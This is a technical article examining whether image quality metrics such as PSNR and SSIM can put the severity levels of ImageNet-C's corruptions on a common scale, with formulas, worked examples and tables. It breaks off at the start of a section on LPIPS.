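# Image quality metrics as a common scale for the severity of image corruptions

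## Severity levels in ImageNet-C and what would make them comparable

Corruption robustness is the ability of a computer vision system to keep recognising things in images degraded by ordinary problems such as sensor noise, poor focus, fog or heavy JPEG compression. Researchers test it by taking clean photographs with known labels, degrading them with software and counting how many more mistakes a classifier makes. The usual benchmark has several corruption types, each at a few numbered severity levels. Averaging results at level 3 across corruption types assumes that level 3 is equally severe for each type, which it may not be. For example, fog at level 3 could hide an animal that is still clearly visible after a level 3 change in brightness.

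One remedy is to replace the level number with a measurement of how much each corrupted image differs from its clean original. Image compression engineers already use such measurements, called full-reference metrics because they require the original for comparison. PSNR puts the mean squared pixel error on a decibel scale. SSIM compares local mean, contrast and correlation. LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' features in a trained neural network, and VIF uses a model to estimate the share of the original's visual information that survives the corruption. Each metric gives a number for any corruption type, so each could in principle serve as a common scale. Whether equal scores mean equal damage must be tested empirically, and the answer depends on the kind of damage being considered.

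### Fifteen types, five settings each

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, whose design many later benchmarks copy. It applies 15 types of corruption, generated by software, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, which gives 75 degraded versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in total. Some types include random variation, so no two photographs get the same fog cloud. All the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so those in the Gaussian noise folder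 also have a little compression damage.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the levels as running from "negligible to pulverizing". They state no rule for choosing the settings behind them. The settings are simply lists of numbers in the code, and the severity level is a position in the list. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, carries an adapted copy of that code in which the lists are easy to read:

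| Corruption type and its parameter | Levels 1 to 5, images over 64 pixels wide | Levels 1 to 5, images up to 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation, on a 0–1 pixel scale | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Brightness: amount added, on a 0–1 scale | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Contrast: share of the original contrast kept | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 |
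| JPEG compression: quality setting | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 |

For full-sized images, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each level. For brightness, the code converts the picture to hue, saturation and value, adds a constant to the value of every pixel, and clips any result above the maximum. That constant grows by the same amount with each level. The contrast corruption keeps 40% of the picture's variation around its mean colour at level 1, then 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. By level 5, a picture that used the full range of 255 brightness steps has about 13 left. Each corruption defines its steps differently, and nothing in these settings makes level 3 of one as severe as level 3 of another.

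Some types have no single severity parameter. Snow takes seven numbers per level, and the one that sets how much the code enlarges the flakes goes 3, 2, 4, 4.5, 2.5 over the five levels. Frosted glass blur takes a smoothing width, a maximum pixel displacement and a number of passes, and the number of passes goes 2, 1, 3, 2, 2. Elastic transformation changes from broad warps to fine jitter between levels 2 and 3, because the code smooths its distortion over 8% of the image width at level 2 and over 1% at level 3. Saturate, one of four extra types meant for validation, drains colour at levels 1 and 2 and exaggerates it at levels 3 to 5. Presumably someone looked at the results and found them increasingly bad. That is a reasonable way to make a test set, but it only orders the levels within each type.

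*DISTRACT* (2026), a later benchmark that applies blur, noise, pixelation and compression to video, uses severity levels only to rank distortions within each perturbation and explicitly does not claim that the levels are perceptually equivalent across perturbations. Its supplement reports PSNR and SSIM as descriptive diagnostics. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) finds that severity schedules from different research communities also rarely have the same meaning.

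Users of ImageNet-C still decide by eye which levels are fair. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a concept, in this case a corruption, can be removed from a vision model's internal representation of an image. It leaves out level 5 because the damage often obscures the target object and makes classification impractical. It bases this decision on sample pictures of fog, frost and Gaussian noise, and on the accuracy drops of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. It reports no test with human viewers, and it drops level 5 for every corruption type, including brightness, where the object may be perfectly visible. Gaussian noise noticeably worsens CLIP's results from level 3, but shot noise does so only from level 4, so the same level doesn't represent the same severity for that model even between two types of noise.

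The opposite habit, testing on level 5 alone, is just as common. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies models that adjust themselves to incoming images during use, does this and cites earlier papers as precedent. Some researchers therefore use level 5 as their standard test condition while others consider it unusable, and both could be right for some of the 15 corruption types.

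### What dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their types differ in difficulty, and they gave fog and brightness as the example: fog more often obscures the object's class. Their answer was to leave the images alone and correct the scoring. Let $E_f(c,s)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at level $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c) = \frac{E_f(c,1) + E_f(c,2) + \dots + E_f(c,5)}{E_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(c,1) + E_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(c,2) + \dots + E_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(c,5)}$$

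and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet is the convolutional network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton from 2012. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet makes.

The denominators, AlexNet's error rates, vary widely between corruption types. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of the clean validation images. Averaged over the five severity levels, it misclassifies 88.6% under Gaussian noise, 85.3% under reduced contrast, 81.9% under fog, 60.7% under JPEG compression and 56.5% under brightness. ResNet-50, a later and better network, has corruption errors of 80 for Gaussian noise and 57 for brightness, which correspond to raw error rates of about 71% and 32%. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates narrows the ratio between the two from 2.2 to 1.4, which keeps the hard types from dominating the average.

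The correction depends on the network in the denominator, and changing that network can change how models rank. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets everything wrong, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) accordingly gives the formula with an unnamed baseline. Suppose model A makes 10 percentage points fewer errors than model B under Gaussian noise, B makes 8 points fewer than A under brightness, and they tie elsewhere. Against a baseline that is always wrong, A wins, 10 to 8. Against AlexNet, whose error rates are 88.6% on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness, A's lead becomes 10/88.6, or 0.113, and B's becomes 8/56.5, or 0.142, so B wins. Dividing by this one old network's error rates makes a percentage point on brightness count as much as 1.57 points on Gaussian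 noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, to isolate the decline that corruption causes. This widens the gap between the weights given to different corruptions. AlexNet's error rises by 13.0 points under brightness changes and 45.1 under Gaussian noise, so a point on brightness now counts about three and a half times as much as a point on noise. Small denominators also produce some extreme scores. SqueezeNet, a compact network with about AlexNet's clean accuracy, has a corruption error of 134 on JPEG compression and a relative corruption error of 229.

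Dividing by AlexNet's error does not make the severity levels comparable. For each corruption type, the formula adds up the error rates at all five levels before dividing, so it never compares ResNet-50 with AlexNet at level 3 alone. AlexNet's error rates also don't show which images people find difficult. Hendrycks and Dietterich name snow, blur and pixelation among the corruptions that do not confuse people, yet AlexNet gets 86.7% of the snow images wrong. Showing that a network fails where a person would succeed therefore requires separate evidence of where people succeed.

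### Four quantities and an overexposed dog

"Severity" in this literature can mean four things. It can be the parameter value set in the code, or the distance from the original image as measured by a full-reference metric. It can also be perceived quality, which is how good, or how close to the original, people judge the image to be. Finally, it can be recognizability, the probability that people correctly name the object in the degraded image.

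In a photograph of a dark grey dog on black asphalt, the dog might have a value of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale and the asphalt 0.1. Brightness at level 5, the benchmark's highest setting for that corruption, adds 0.5 to both, giving a pale dog at 0.8 on grey ground at 0.6. The pixel-by-pixel distance is also very large, because every pixel changes by 0.5, more than the typical pixel changes under ImageNet-C's harshest Gaussian noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.38. Perceived quality drops too, since most people would call the photograph badly overexposed. But the dog still differs from the ground by 0.2 and its outline is intact, so anyone who could name it before can name it now. The Gaussian noise changes the pixels less on average, yet it swamps a difference of 0.2.

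The same setting does more damage to a photograph of a white dog on snow. If the fur and snow have values between 0.6 and 0.95, adding 0.5 and clipping sets them all to the maximum, which erases the shading and leaves only the nose and eyes visible. So the same parameter value can have no effect on how recognizable one photograph is and make another nearly unrecognizable.

Image quality researchers do calibrate their levels to people, but they use perceived quality, which is a different one of these quantities. *DistortBench* (2026), a test of whether vision-language models can identify distortions, takes 25 of its 27 distortion types from KADID-10k, a set of distorted photographs with human ratings. KADID-10k has five parameter values per type, chosen so that perceived degradation would grow in even steps. Thirty raters then scored the results online, and their ratings agreed closely in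 rank order with laboratory ratings from an older dataset (a Spearman correlation of 0.923). These levels were set with far more care than ImageNet-C's. The overexposed dog would rightly rate badly on such a scale. For machines, at least, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy* warns against substituting perceived quality for task performance, because although the two are correlated, an improvement in perceived quality need not improve detection or recognition.

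Recognizability matters most for a robustness benchmark, because a network's mistake is evidence of a defect only if people can still recognize what the picture shows, such as a dog in an overexposed photo. It is also harder to measure, since it takes many viewers for each picture and a decision about what counts as the right name. Many people who see a dog cannot name its breed, for example. A metric that a computer can evaluate in milliseconds is therefore appealing, provided it tracks recognizability.

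### What a common scale must satisfy

A metric would have to meet four conditions before its score could replace the level number:

- (a) Within a corruption type, the score worsens steadily as the parameter gets harsher.
- (b) Equal scores on different types mean equal recognizability.
- (c) This holds for each image, and not only on average over a dataset.
- (d) It holds across image sizes and datasets.

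Steady worsening within a corruption type is the easy requirement, and benchmark makers do check versions of it. *AegisBench* (2026), on finding people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, applies each of its nine corruptions to the same 20 images and tests whether the average effect grows with the level. Eight pass directly, but because the corruptions are random, a single image can still come out worse at a lower level than at a higher one. In *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests models that count people in crowds, average degradation across models rises at each of three levels for all 23 corruptions, though this may not hold for a particular image or model. The size of the increase varies greatly between corruptions. For far-field defocus, degradation goes from 17.71% at the lightest level to 181.89% at the heaviest, while for several others it barely differs between levels.

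A common severity scale depends on condition (b), equal recognizability at equal score. Let $q$ be the metric's score and $R$ the recognizability. Within one corruption type $c$, a metric that works well gives some curve $R = g_c(q)$, but a common scale needs the same curve $g$ for all types. A metric can rank five levels of blur and five levels of noise perfectly and still fail because the two curves lie far apart. If people name 80% of the objects in noisy images and 40% of the objects in blurred images at the same score, then matching on that score builds a benchmark where blur is much harder than noise, even though the two are labeled as equally severe. A high overall correlation between the metric and recognizability does not rule this out, since recognizability can change steeply with the score in every type while large gaps remain between types.

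The per-image condition is needed because averages can mislead even when a metric is otherwise perfect. Suppose damage is scored from 0 to 1, and people recognise every object up to 0.7 and none beyond it, whatever the type of corruption. If one corruption gives every image a score of 0.5 and another gives half of them 0.2 and half 0.8, the mean scores are the same, but people recognise all the objects under the first and only half under the second. Recognition tends to fall nonlinearly as damage increases, so the spread of scores matters as much as the mean. Because the objects in some clean photographs are harder to name than those in others, no damage score could make all images with equal scores equally recognisable. The condition can only require that two corruptions of the *same* photograph with equal scores leave it equally recognisable.

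The table above shows that the same severity level corresponds to different corruption strengths at different image sizes. Gaussian noise at level 5 on a 32-pixel image has a standard deviation of 0.10, which falls between levels 1 and 2 on a full-sized image. Brightness at level 5 on the small image equals level 3 on the large one, and JPEG compression at level 5 on the small image is milder than level 1 on the large one. Evidently a small image has less detail to lose, and Hendrycks and Dietterich retuned each list of settings separately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of their paper, reported that results on 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

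Larger images pose a different problem because the blur radius is fixed in pixels. At level 5, defocus blur uses a disk with a radius of 10 pixels, and YAMLE applies it to any image more than 64 pixels wide. That radius is 4.5% of the width of a 224-pixel image and 1% of the width of a 1,000-pixel one, where it might only soften the fur. People do run these functions on images of many sizes, and the Python package imagecorruptions extends them to any dimensions and aspect ratio, according to its page on the Python Package Index. *AegisBench* states blur lengths and similar parameters per 1,000 pixels of the longer image side. This is a sensible way to keep them constant relative to the frame, though the object may still take up any share of the frame.

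### Matching severity by score

If a metric met the conditions, rebuilding the levels would be routine. For each corruption type, one would apply a range of parameter values to a set of images, compute the score for each value, and plot score against parameter. One would then choose five target scores, one for each level, and read off the parameter value at which each curve reaches each target. Values that reach the same target are matched in severity across corruption types.

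The curves are seldom straight, so they need to be plotted. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2025) tabulates such curves for a method that enlarges degraded images. It measures perceptual severity at a grid of settings, using the same clean images throughout, and interpolates linearly between neighbouring settings. At the midpoint of its parameter range, Gaussian blur has already reached 72% of its severity range, while JPEG compression has reached 46%. Blur reaches half its severity range at a setting of 1.3 and three quarters at 2.2, so linear interpolation puts 60% at about 1.66. For JPEG, the same method puts 60% at a quality setting of about 52. These two settings are not necessarily equally severe, because each percentage refers to that corruption type's own range. Comparing severity across types requires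 a score with the same units for all of them, as well as condition (b).

The root-mean-square pixel difference from the original gives a simple example of how to match severity across corruptions, and of how matching can fail. For Gaussian noise, this difference equals the standard deviation of the noise, ignoring clipping at black and white. The contrast code pulls every pixel towards the mean colour and keeps a share $k$ of its deviation, so the difference is $(1-k)\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the image's own pixels. Matching contrast to Gaussian noise at level 2 requires a difference of 0.12. A high-contrast photograph with $s = 0.25$ needs $k = 0.52$, which is milder than any contrast level in ImageNet-C. A flatter one with $s = 0.15$ needs $k = 0.2$, which is level 3. A misty scene with $s = 0.10$ cannot reach the target, since even a uniform grey image differs from the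 original by only 0.10.

So a benchmark builder has to choose between one setting per corruption type and one per image. With one setting per type, the curve is averaged over many images, every photograph gets the same $k$, and the photographs meet the target only on average. At $k = 0.52$, the flatter photograph reaches only 0.072, 60% of the target. The advantage of this choice is that the setting keeps a physical meaning (the same fog, the same lens) and anyone can reproduce it from a short table, as with the original levels.

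With one setting per image, software searches for the parameter that brings each photograph to the target score, which removes the spread in scores by construction. Random corruptions also need a fixed random pattern for each image, because a new noise pattern or fog cloud would shift the score from one trial setting to the next. *DISTRACT* already does this for noise, using the same pattern for a given video frame at every severity. The larger risk is that the search relies on the metric being right for every photograph. By pixel difference, the flatter photograph must lose 80% of its contrast and the lively one 48% to count as equally damaged. If a viewer would then find the flat one far harder to read, the search has made the benchmark less even than the fixed setting did.

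Two practical limits apply whichever way one chooses. First, all the curves must reach the target, so the corruption type with the lowest ceiling sets the highest usable level for the whole suite. Second, snow and frosted glass blur each have several parameters, so their curves have no single horizontal axis. One has to vary one parameter and fix the rest, or trace a path through the existing five settings, and different paths can reach the same score with snowflakes of quite different sizes. If people can name the object behind fine snow but not behind coarse snow at that score, condition (b) fails within a single corruption type.

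## PSNR and SSIM: what they count as equal damage

Matching contrast to noise by root-mean-square pixel difference, as in the example above, is equivalent to matching by PSNR, which expresses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. SSIM compares small areas of the original and corrupted images, measuring error relative to the variation in each area and scoring changes in brightness separately. The contrast setting that matches a given noise level under SSIM therefore differs from the one that matches it under PSNR, and neither match is based on evidence about how people recognise objects.

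### Squared error in decibels

Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the values of pixel $i$ in the clean and degraded images, and $N$ the number of pixels. Then

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $L$ is the range of possible pixel values: 255 for ordinary 8-bit images, or 1 if values run from 0 to 1. For colour images the average usually covers the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Doubling the squared error costs about 3 dB, and multiplying it by ten costs 10 dB.

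For pixel values on a 0–1 scale, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ has a mean squared error of $s^2$ and so a PSNR of $-20\log_{10}s$. ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise, with $s = 0.08$, gives 21.9 dB, and its harshest, with $s = 0.38$, gives 8.4 dB. These figures ignore clipping, which keeps noise from making a black pixel darker or a white one lighter, and so reduces the error. At $s = 0.38$, clipping raises the PSNR to about 10.0 dB on a mid-grey image and 11.5 dB on a black or white one.

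Adding 0.5 to every pixel gives a PSNR of 6.0 dB, so the overexposed grey dog scores worse than it would under the strongest noise. PSNR also ranks the two dog photographs in the wrong order. If the white dog and its snow average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, raising every pixel to the maximum gives a mean squared error of 0.05 and a PSNR of 13.0 dB. The nearly erased white dog therefore scores 7 dB better than the grey dog, which is still clearly visible.

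Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, trace such failures to information that the sum of squared errors leaves out. The sum stays the same if the pixels of both images are shuffled in the same way, if the same error is added to a different photograph, or if the sign of the error is flipped at any pixel. It also weights every pixel equally. In one demonstration, two altered versions of a photograph both have a mean squared error of 400 on the 0–255 scale, or a PSNR of 22.1 dB. Adding the same constant to every pixel makes one version slightly brighter, while randomly adding or subtracting that constant at each pixel covers the other in grain.

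### SSIM's three comparisons

Wang and Bovik are two of the inventors of SSIM, which they offer as an alternative. It compares a small window of the clean image with the window at the same position in the degraded one. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the two mean pixel values, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. SSIM is the product of a luminance, a contrast and a structure term:

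$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The first term equals 1 when the windows' means agree, and the second when their standard deviations agree. The third is the correlation coefficient between the windows, apart from its constant. The constants keep the ratios stable where a window is nearly black or nearly flat. The usual choice is $C_1=(0.01L)^2$, $C_2=(0.03L)^2$ and $C_3=C_2/2$. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the index to floating-point data, quotes the inventors' description of these values as "somewhat arbitrary". The standard window is 11 pixels square, with Gaussian weights that favour the centre. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the image's score is the average over all positions.

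SSIM handles the two dogs better than PSNR does. Adding a constant leaves contrast and structure unchanged, so brightening the dark dog lowers only the luminance term. That term is 0.66 on the dog, where the mean rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and 0.32 on the asphalt, where the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.6. A window that straddles the dog's outline scores 0.53 after the brightness change and about 0.13 under the harshest Gaussian noise, ignoring clipping. On the white dog, clipping flattens a window of fur completely, and the window scores 0.08 if the fur had a standard deviation of 0.1 before the change.

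The luminance term depends on relative change, which makes it very sensitive near black. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical study of the index, shows this with pairs of plain grey images. Two mid-greys that differ by 2 steps out of 255 score almost 1. Black and a grey of 2 are just as hard for a viewer to tell apart, but they score 0.62. Black and a grey of 26, which is still very dark, score 0.01. A slight brightening can therefore lower the SSIM of a night scene far more than that of a daylight scene, regardless of how it affects the visibility of objects.

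### Three corruptions at SSIM 0.8

To see which contrast, noise and blur settings SSIM equates, take a window whose mean the corruption preserves, and ignore the constants. The luminance term is then 1 and the other two combine into

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Write $v$ for the variance of the clean window.

- Scaling the contrast by $k$ changes the variance to $k^2v$ and makes the covariance $kv$. The score is $2k/(1+k^2)$.
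- Independent noise of variance $n$ raises the variance to $v+n$ and leaves the covariance at $v$. The score is $2v/(2v+n)$.
- Blur that keeps a fraction $f$ of the variance, by deleting fine detail and leaving the rest alone, makes both the new variance and the covariance $fv$. The score is $2f/(1+f)$. Real blurs weaken detail gradually, which gives a slightly higher score for the same $f$.

All three reach 0.8 at quite ordinary settings:

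| Change within the window | Contrast term | Structure term | Squared error | PSNR if $v=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast halved ($k=1/2$) | 0.80 | 1.00 | $0.25v$ | 20.0 dB |
| Noise with half the signal's variance ($n=v/2$) | 0.98 | 0.82 | $0.50v$ | 17.0 dB |
| Blur that removes a third of the variance ($f=2/3$) | 0.98 | 0.82 | $0.33v$ | 18.8 dB |

The rows have equal SSIM scores but differ by up to 3 dB in PSNR. The noise and blur rows also match in both of SSIM's terms. Noise multiplies the standard deviation by 1.22 and blur divides it by 1.22, and the contrast term is the same for a ratio and its inverse. The general form of SSIM allows different weights for its terms, but no choice of weights would give this noise and this blur different scores. By the same symmetry, doubling the contrast scores 0.8, as halving it does, but its squared error is $v$, which is 6 dB worse in PSNR.

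This arithmetic does not imply that the three corruptions are equally harmful to recognition. Doubling every pixel's distance from the mean would undo the halved contrast, apart from rounding, but no such operation restores the detail that the blur removed.

Equal PSNR can produce an even worse match. Removing all the contrast from a window leaves plain grey, with a squared error of $v$. Adding noise of variance $v$ gives the same squared error, so both have a PSNR of 14.0 dB when $v=0.04$. SSIM is 0 for the plain grey window and 0.67 for the noisy one, which still contains the dog.

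Even so, the two metrics are close relatives. With equal means and no constants, the squared error within a window is exactly

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (1-\mathrm{SSIM})\,(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2)$$

In the table, the total variance in the second bracket is $1.25v$, $2.5v$ and $1.67v$, and the squared errors listed are a fifth of these values. Noise adds variance, so it can have a larger squared error at the same SSIM. *Understanding SSIM* describes two earlier analyses of how SSIM relates to squared error. Dosselmann and Yang compared SSIM without its constants to squared error in the same windows, and found that one explained between 93% and 100% of the variation in the other. Horé and Ziou showed that PSNR is roughly a linear function of SSIM between 0.2 and 0.8 when the mean brightness hardly changes. *Understanding SSIM* concludes that calling SSIM a perceptual measure is questionable, given that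 squared error isn't one.

That criticism is strongest for a single window. Variance differs across a whole photograph, so average SSIM can依 fail to track average squared error. Suppose a small bird fills 10% of a photograph and smooth sky fills the rest, with standard deviations of 0.2 within windows on the bird and 0.02 within windows of sky. ImageNet-C's lightest Gaussian noise has the same squared error everywhere, but with the constants included, SSIM is 0.93 on the bird and 0.21 on the sky, for an average of 0.28. If a flat rectangle in the sky's average grey replaces the entire photograph, the sky windows score 0.69 because they had almost no variation to lose, and the average is at least 0.62 even if the bird windows score 0. Light noise therefore lowers this photograph's SSIM far more than erasing the bird does.

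This matters for anyone who matches severity image by image. A search for a blur as severe as that noise would keep increasing the blur until the score reached 0.28, and the bird would disappear long before then. Condition (c) from the previous section, that two corruptions of the same photograph with equal scores leave it equally recognizable, fails badly here. The problem would be much smaller for a photograph of a bird among leaves, because blur would also reduce the variance of the background.

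### Equal error in a portrait of Einstein

The best-known example used against squared error is a portrait of Albert Einstein that Wang and Bovik distorted in several ways. They tuned six of the distortions to almost the same mean squared error, equivalent to a PSNR of 23.2 to 23.3 dB. They also report CW-SSIM, a variant of SSIM described below.

| Distortion | MSE | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
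| Luminance shift | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretch | 306 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Impulse noise | 313 | 0.730 | 0.811 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Rotation, either way | 577–590 | 0.549–0.551 | 0.916–0.917 |
| Zooming out | 694 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Sideways shift, either way | 871–873 | 0.399–0.404 | 0.933 |

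The brightened portrait looks nearly perfect and the blurred and compressed ones look poor, so PSNR is a bad guide to quality here. SSIM ranks the first six more sensibly. Readers have to judge the pictures for themselves because there are no viewer ratings, but few people would dispute that the brightened portrait looks better than the compressed one.

The finer ordering is less certain. Gaussian noise scores below blur in this portrait, although the single-window formulas give blur the lower score at equal error. This is probably for the same reason that the bird photograph scored low. Noise affects smooth areas as heavily as detailed ones, while blur mainly damages edges and texture, where the variance is high. A portrait with a busier background could reverse the order.

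The last three rows show a weakness that PSNR and SSIM share. The rotations, shifts and zoom are small and, by Wang and Bovik's account, barely affect perceived quality, yet they get the highest errors and the lowest SSIM scores in the table. This is because both metrics compare whatever lies at the same coordinates. If fur forms regular light and dark stripes, one pair every eight pixels, a two-pixel shift makes the clean and shifted patterns uncorrelated, so SSIM is 0 and the squared error is $2v$. A four-pixel shift puts light stripes on dark ones, giving an SSIM of −1 and an error of $4v$. Erasing the stripes gives an error of only $v$. A two-pixel shift, less than 1% of the width of a 224-pixel image, therefore gives a PSNR 3 dB lower than erasing the stripes does.

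*Understanding SSIM* gives a related example in which nothing moves. It adds a checkerboard pattern of +6 and −6 grey levels to one copy of a photograph, and the inverse pattern to another. The two copies look alike at normal size, but the SSIM between them is negative at many pixels.

ImageNet-C's elastic transformation and frosted glass blur both move pixels about, so matching them to noise by either metric will tend to select very gentle warps. Wang and Bovik acknowledge this problem in SSIM and suggest the complex wavelet version, CW-SSIM, as a remedy. It compares the responses of small wave-shaped filters, each of which has a strength and a phase. A slight shift changes the phase of neighbouring responses by about the same amount, and a change they all share doesn't affect the score. Small rotations and zooms are close to shifts within any small area, so they score well too. Using CW-SSIM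 also changes how other corruptions compare. SSIM scores the noisy portrait slightly lower than the blurred one, while CW-SSIM scores it much higher, at 0.814 against 0.603. A benchmark builder who switched to CW-SSIM to accommodate elastic transformation would therefore have to rematch noise and blur as well.

### Searching for the worst disagreement

Hand-picked examples can make almost any metric look bad. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) automated the search for examples so that they could test both metrics in the same way. Starting from a photograph with added white noise, their algorithm repeatedly changes the pixels to raise SSIM as fast as possible without changing the squared error, until SSIM stops rising. A second run lowers SSIM in the same way. The two resulting images have identical squared error but very different SSIM. Swapping the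 roles of the metrics gives a pair with identical SSIM but very different squared error. If people can easily tell which image in a pair is better, that is evidence against the metric that scores the two as equal.

Ten photographs at ten noise levels gave 200 pairs. Five observers, one of them an author of the paper, saw each pair twice beside the original and picked the image with the higher quality. At low noise levels, everyone was guessing. At middle and high levels, the observers picked the high-SSIM image from the equal-error pairs fairly consistently, but disagreed with one another about the equal-SSIM pairs. Wang and Simoncelli conclude that SSIM is the better model, particularly for strong distortion, but they don't claim that it is a good one. In one equal-SSIM pair, one image looks clearly worse because its damage is concentrated in a few small areas.

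The test provides limited evidence about severe corruption, even though it calls some of its noise levels "high". Its ten starting noise levels range in variance from 1 to 512 on the 255 scale, and the strongest corresponds to 21.0 dB. ImageNet-C's lightest Gaussian noise, at 21.9 dB, is stronger than the other nine. Wang and Simoncelli also point out that synthesised images can look quite unlike any natural corruption, and the search may stop before it finds the greatest possible disagreement. Ma's later *Group MAD Competition* avoids synthesising images by selecting the most informative pairs from 94,880 distorted versions of 4,744 photographs, and uses them to compare 16 quality models.

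Defenders of SSIM mainly cite its agreement with human ratings across large image collections. Wang, in *Applications of Objective Image Quality Assessment Methods*, writes that a handful of newer measures beat squared error and PSNR significantly and consistently on this test. This is a fair reply to *Understanding SSIM*, whose photographic examples are selected cases that its authors judged on one calibrated monitor. A metric can fail on inverted checkerboards and still rank most compressed photographs correctly. But both the ratings and the choices of Wang and Simoncelli's five observers measure perceived quality, and nobody in these experiments had to name the object in the picture.

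### One name, several scores

The agreement with ratings also depends on which SSIM one computes. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, call the index a "bendable ruler" because public software libraries implement it differently. Bovik is among the authors, so the complaint comes from SSIM's own side. They ran the libraries at their default settings on two collections of rated pictures: LIVE, with five distortion types, and TID2013, with 24. These are some of the rank correlations with the ratings:

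| Library | Window | Shrinks large images first | LIVE | TID2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvmaf | 11×11 Gaussian | Yes | 0.946 | 0.755 |
| scikit-video | Gaussian | Yes | 0.950 | 0.742 |
| FFmpeg | 8×8 square, every fourth pixel | No | 0.931 | 0.658 |
| scikit-image | Gaussian | No | 0.925 | 0.628 |
| HDRTools | 8×8 square | No | 0.831 | 0.605 |

Venkataramanan and colleagues attribute the top two libraries' lead to shrinking the images. Every library does worse on TID2013. The collections differ in more than the number of distortion types, but the drop is a reason for concern about a suite with 15 types, since a common scale has to work across types.

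Shrinking an image before scoring it also changes which corruption settings get equal scores. Libvmaf halves an image that is 512 pixels on its shorter side. Averaging blocks of four pixels cuts the variance of independent noise to a quarter, while structure much coarser than the blocks survives. Noise with half the signal's variance scores 0.8 at full size, but after halving it has an eighth of the signal's variance and scores 0.94. Halved contrast scores 0.8 at both sizes. The two corruptions therefore get equal scores in a library that doesn't shrink the image, but clearly different scores in libvmaf.

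Window size has a similar effect. A larger window usually takes in more of the picture's variation but no more noise per pixel. If the picture's variance inside the window rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the score for noise with a variance of 0.02 rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Libraries also differ in how they pad the image's borders, and some leave the borders out of the average. Wang and Simoncelli, who helped invent the index, used an 8×8 window in their experiment and gave more weight to windows with high variance, whereas the original index takes a plain average.

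SSIM can miss a colour corruption entirely when both images are first converted to greyscale, as many users do. A photograph then scores exactly 1 against its own black-and-white version, and *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99. One alternative computes SSIM separately on a brightness channel and two colour channels, then combines them with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives different scores.

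The data range $L$ is the most dangerous setting, because a wrong value still produces plausible scores. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 and the software assumes 255, the constants outweigh the other terms in the formula. A black image then scores 0.87 against a white one, and even the strongest Gaussian noise scores above 0.99. Smaller mistakes are harder to spot. Setting $L$ to 2 instead of 1 raises the score of the noisy sky in the bird photograph from 0.21 to 0.41.

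PSNR varies less between implementations than SSIM does, although users still have to agree on the peak value and the colour channels. A benchmark matched at "SSIM 0.7" needs to include its code, or at least the image size, colour conversion, data range, window, shrinking rule and averaging method. Without those details, someone who adds a new corruption type at 0.7 may be matching it to a different severity.

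## LPIPS and other learned distances

PSNR and SSIM compare pixel values at matching coordinates. A learned distance compares the features a neural network computes from the two images. The best known is LPIPS, which uses a network trained to classify photographs and weights its features to fit people's judgments of similarity. LPIPS agrees with those judgments better than SSIM does, but it makes the severity scale depend on the same kind of system the benchmark is meant to grade.

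### From two images to one distance

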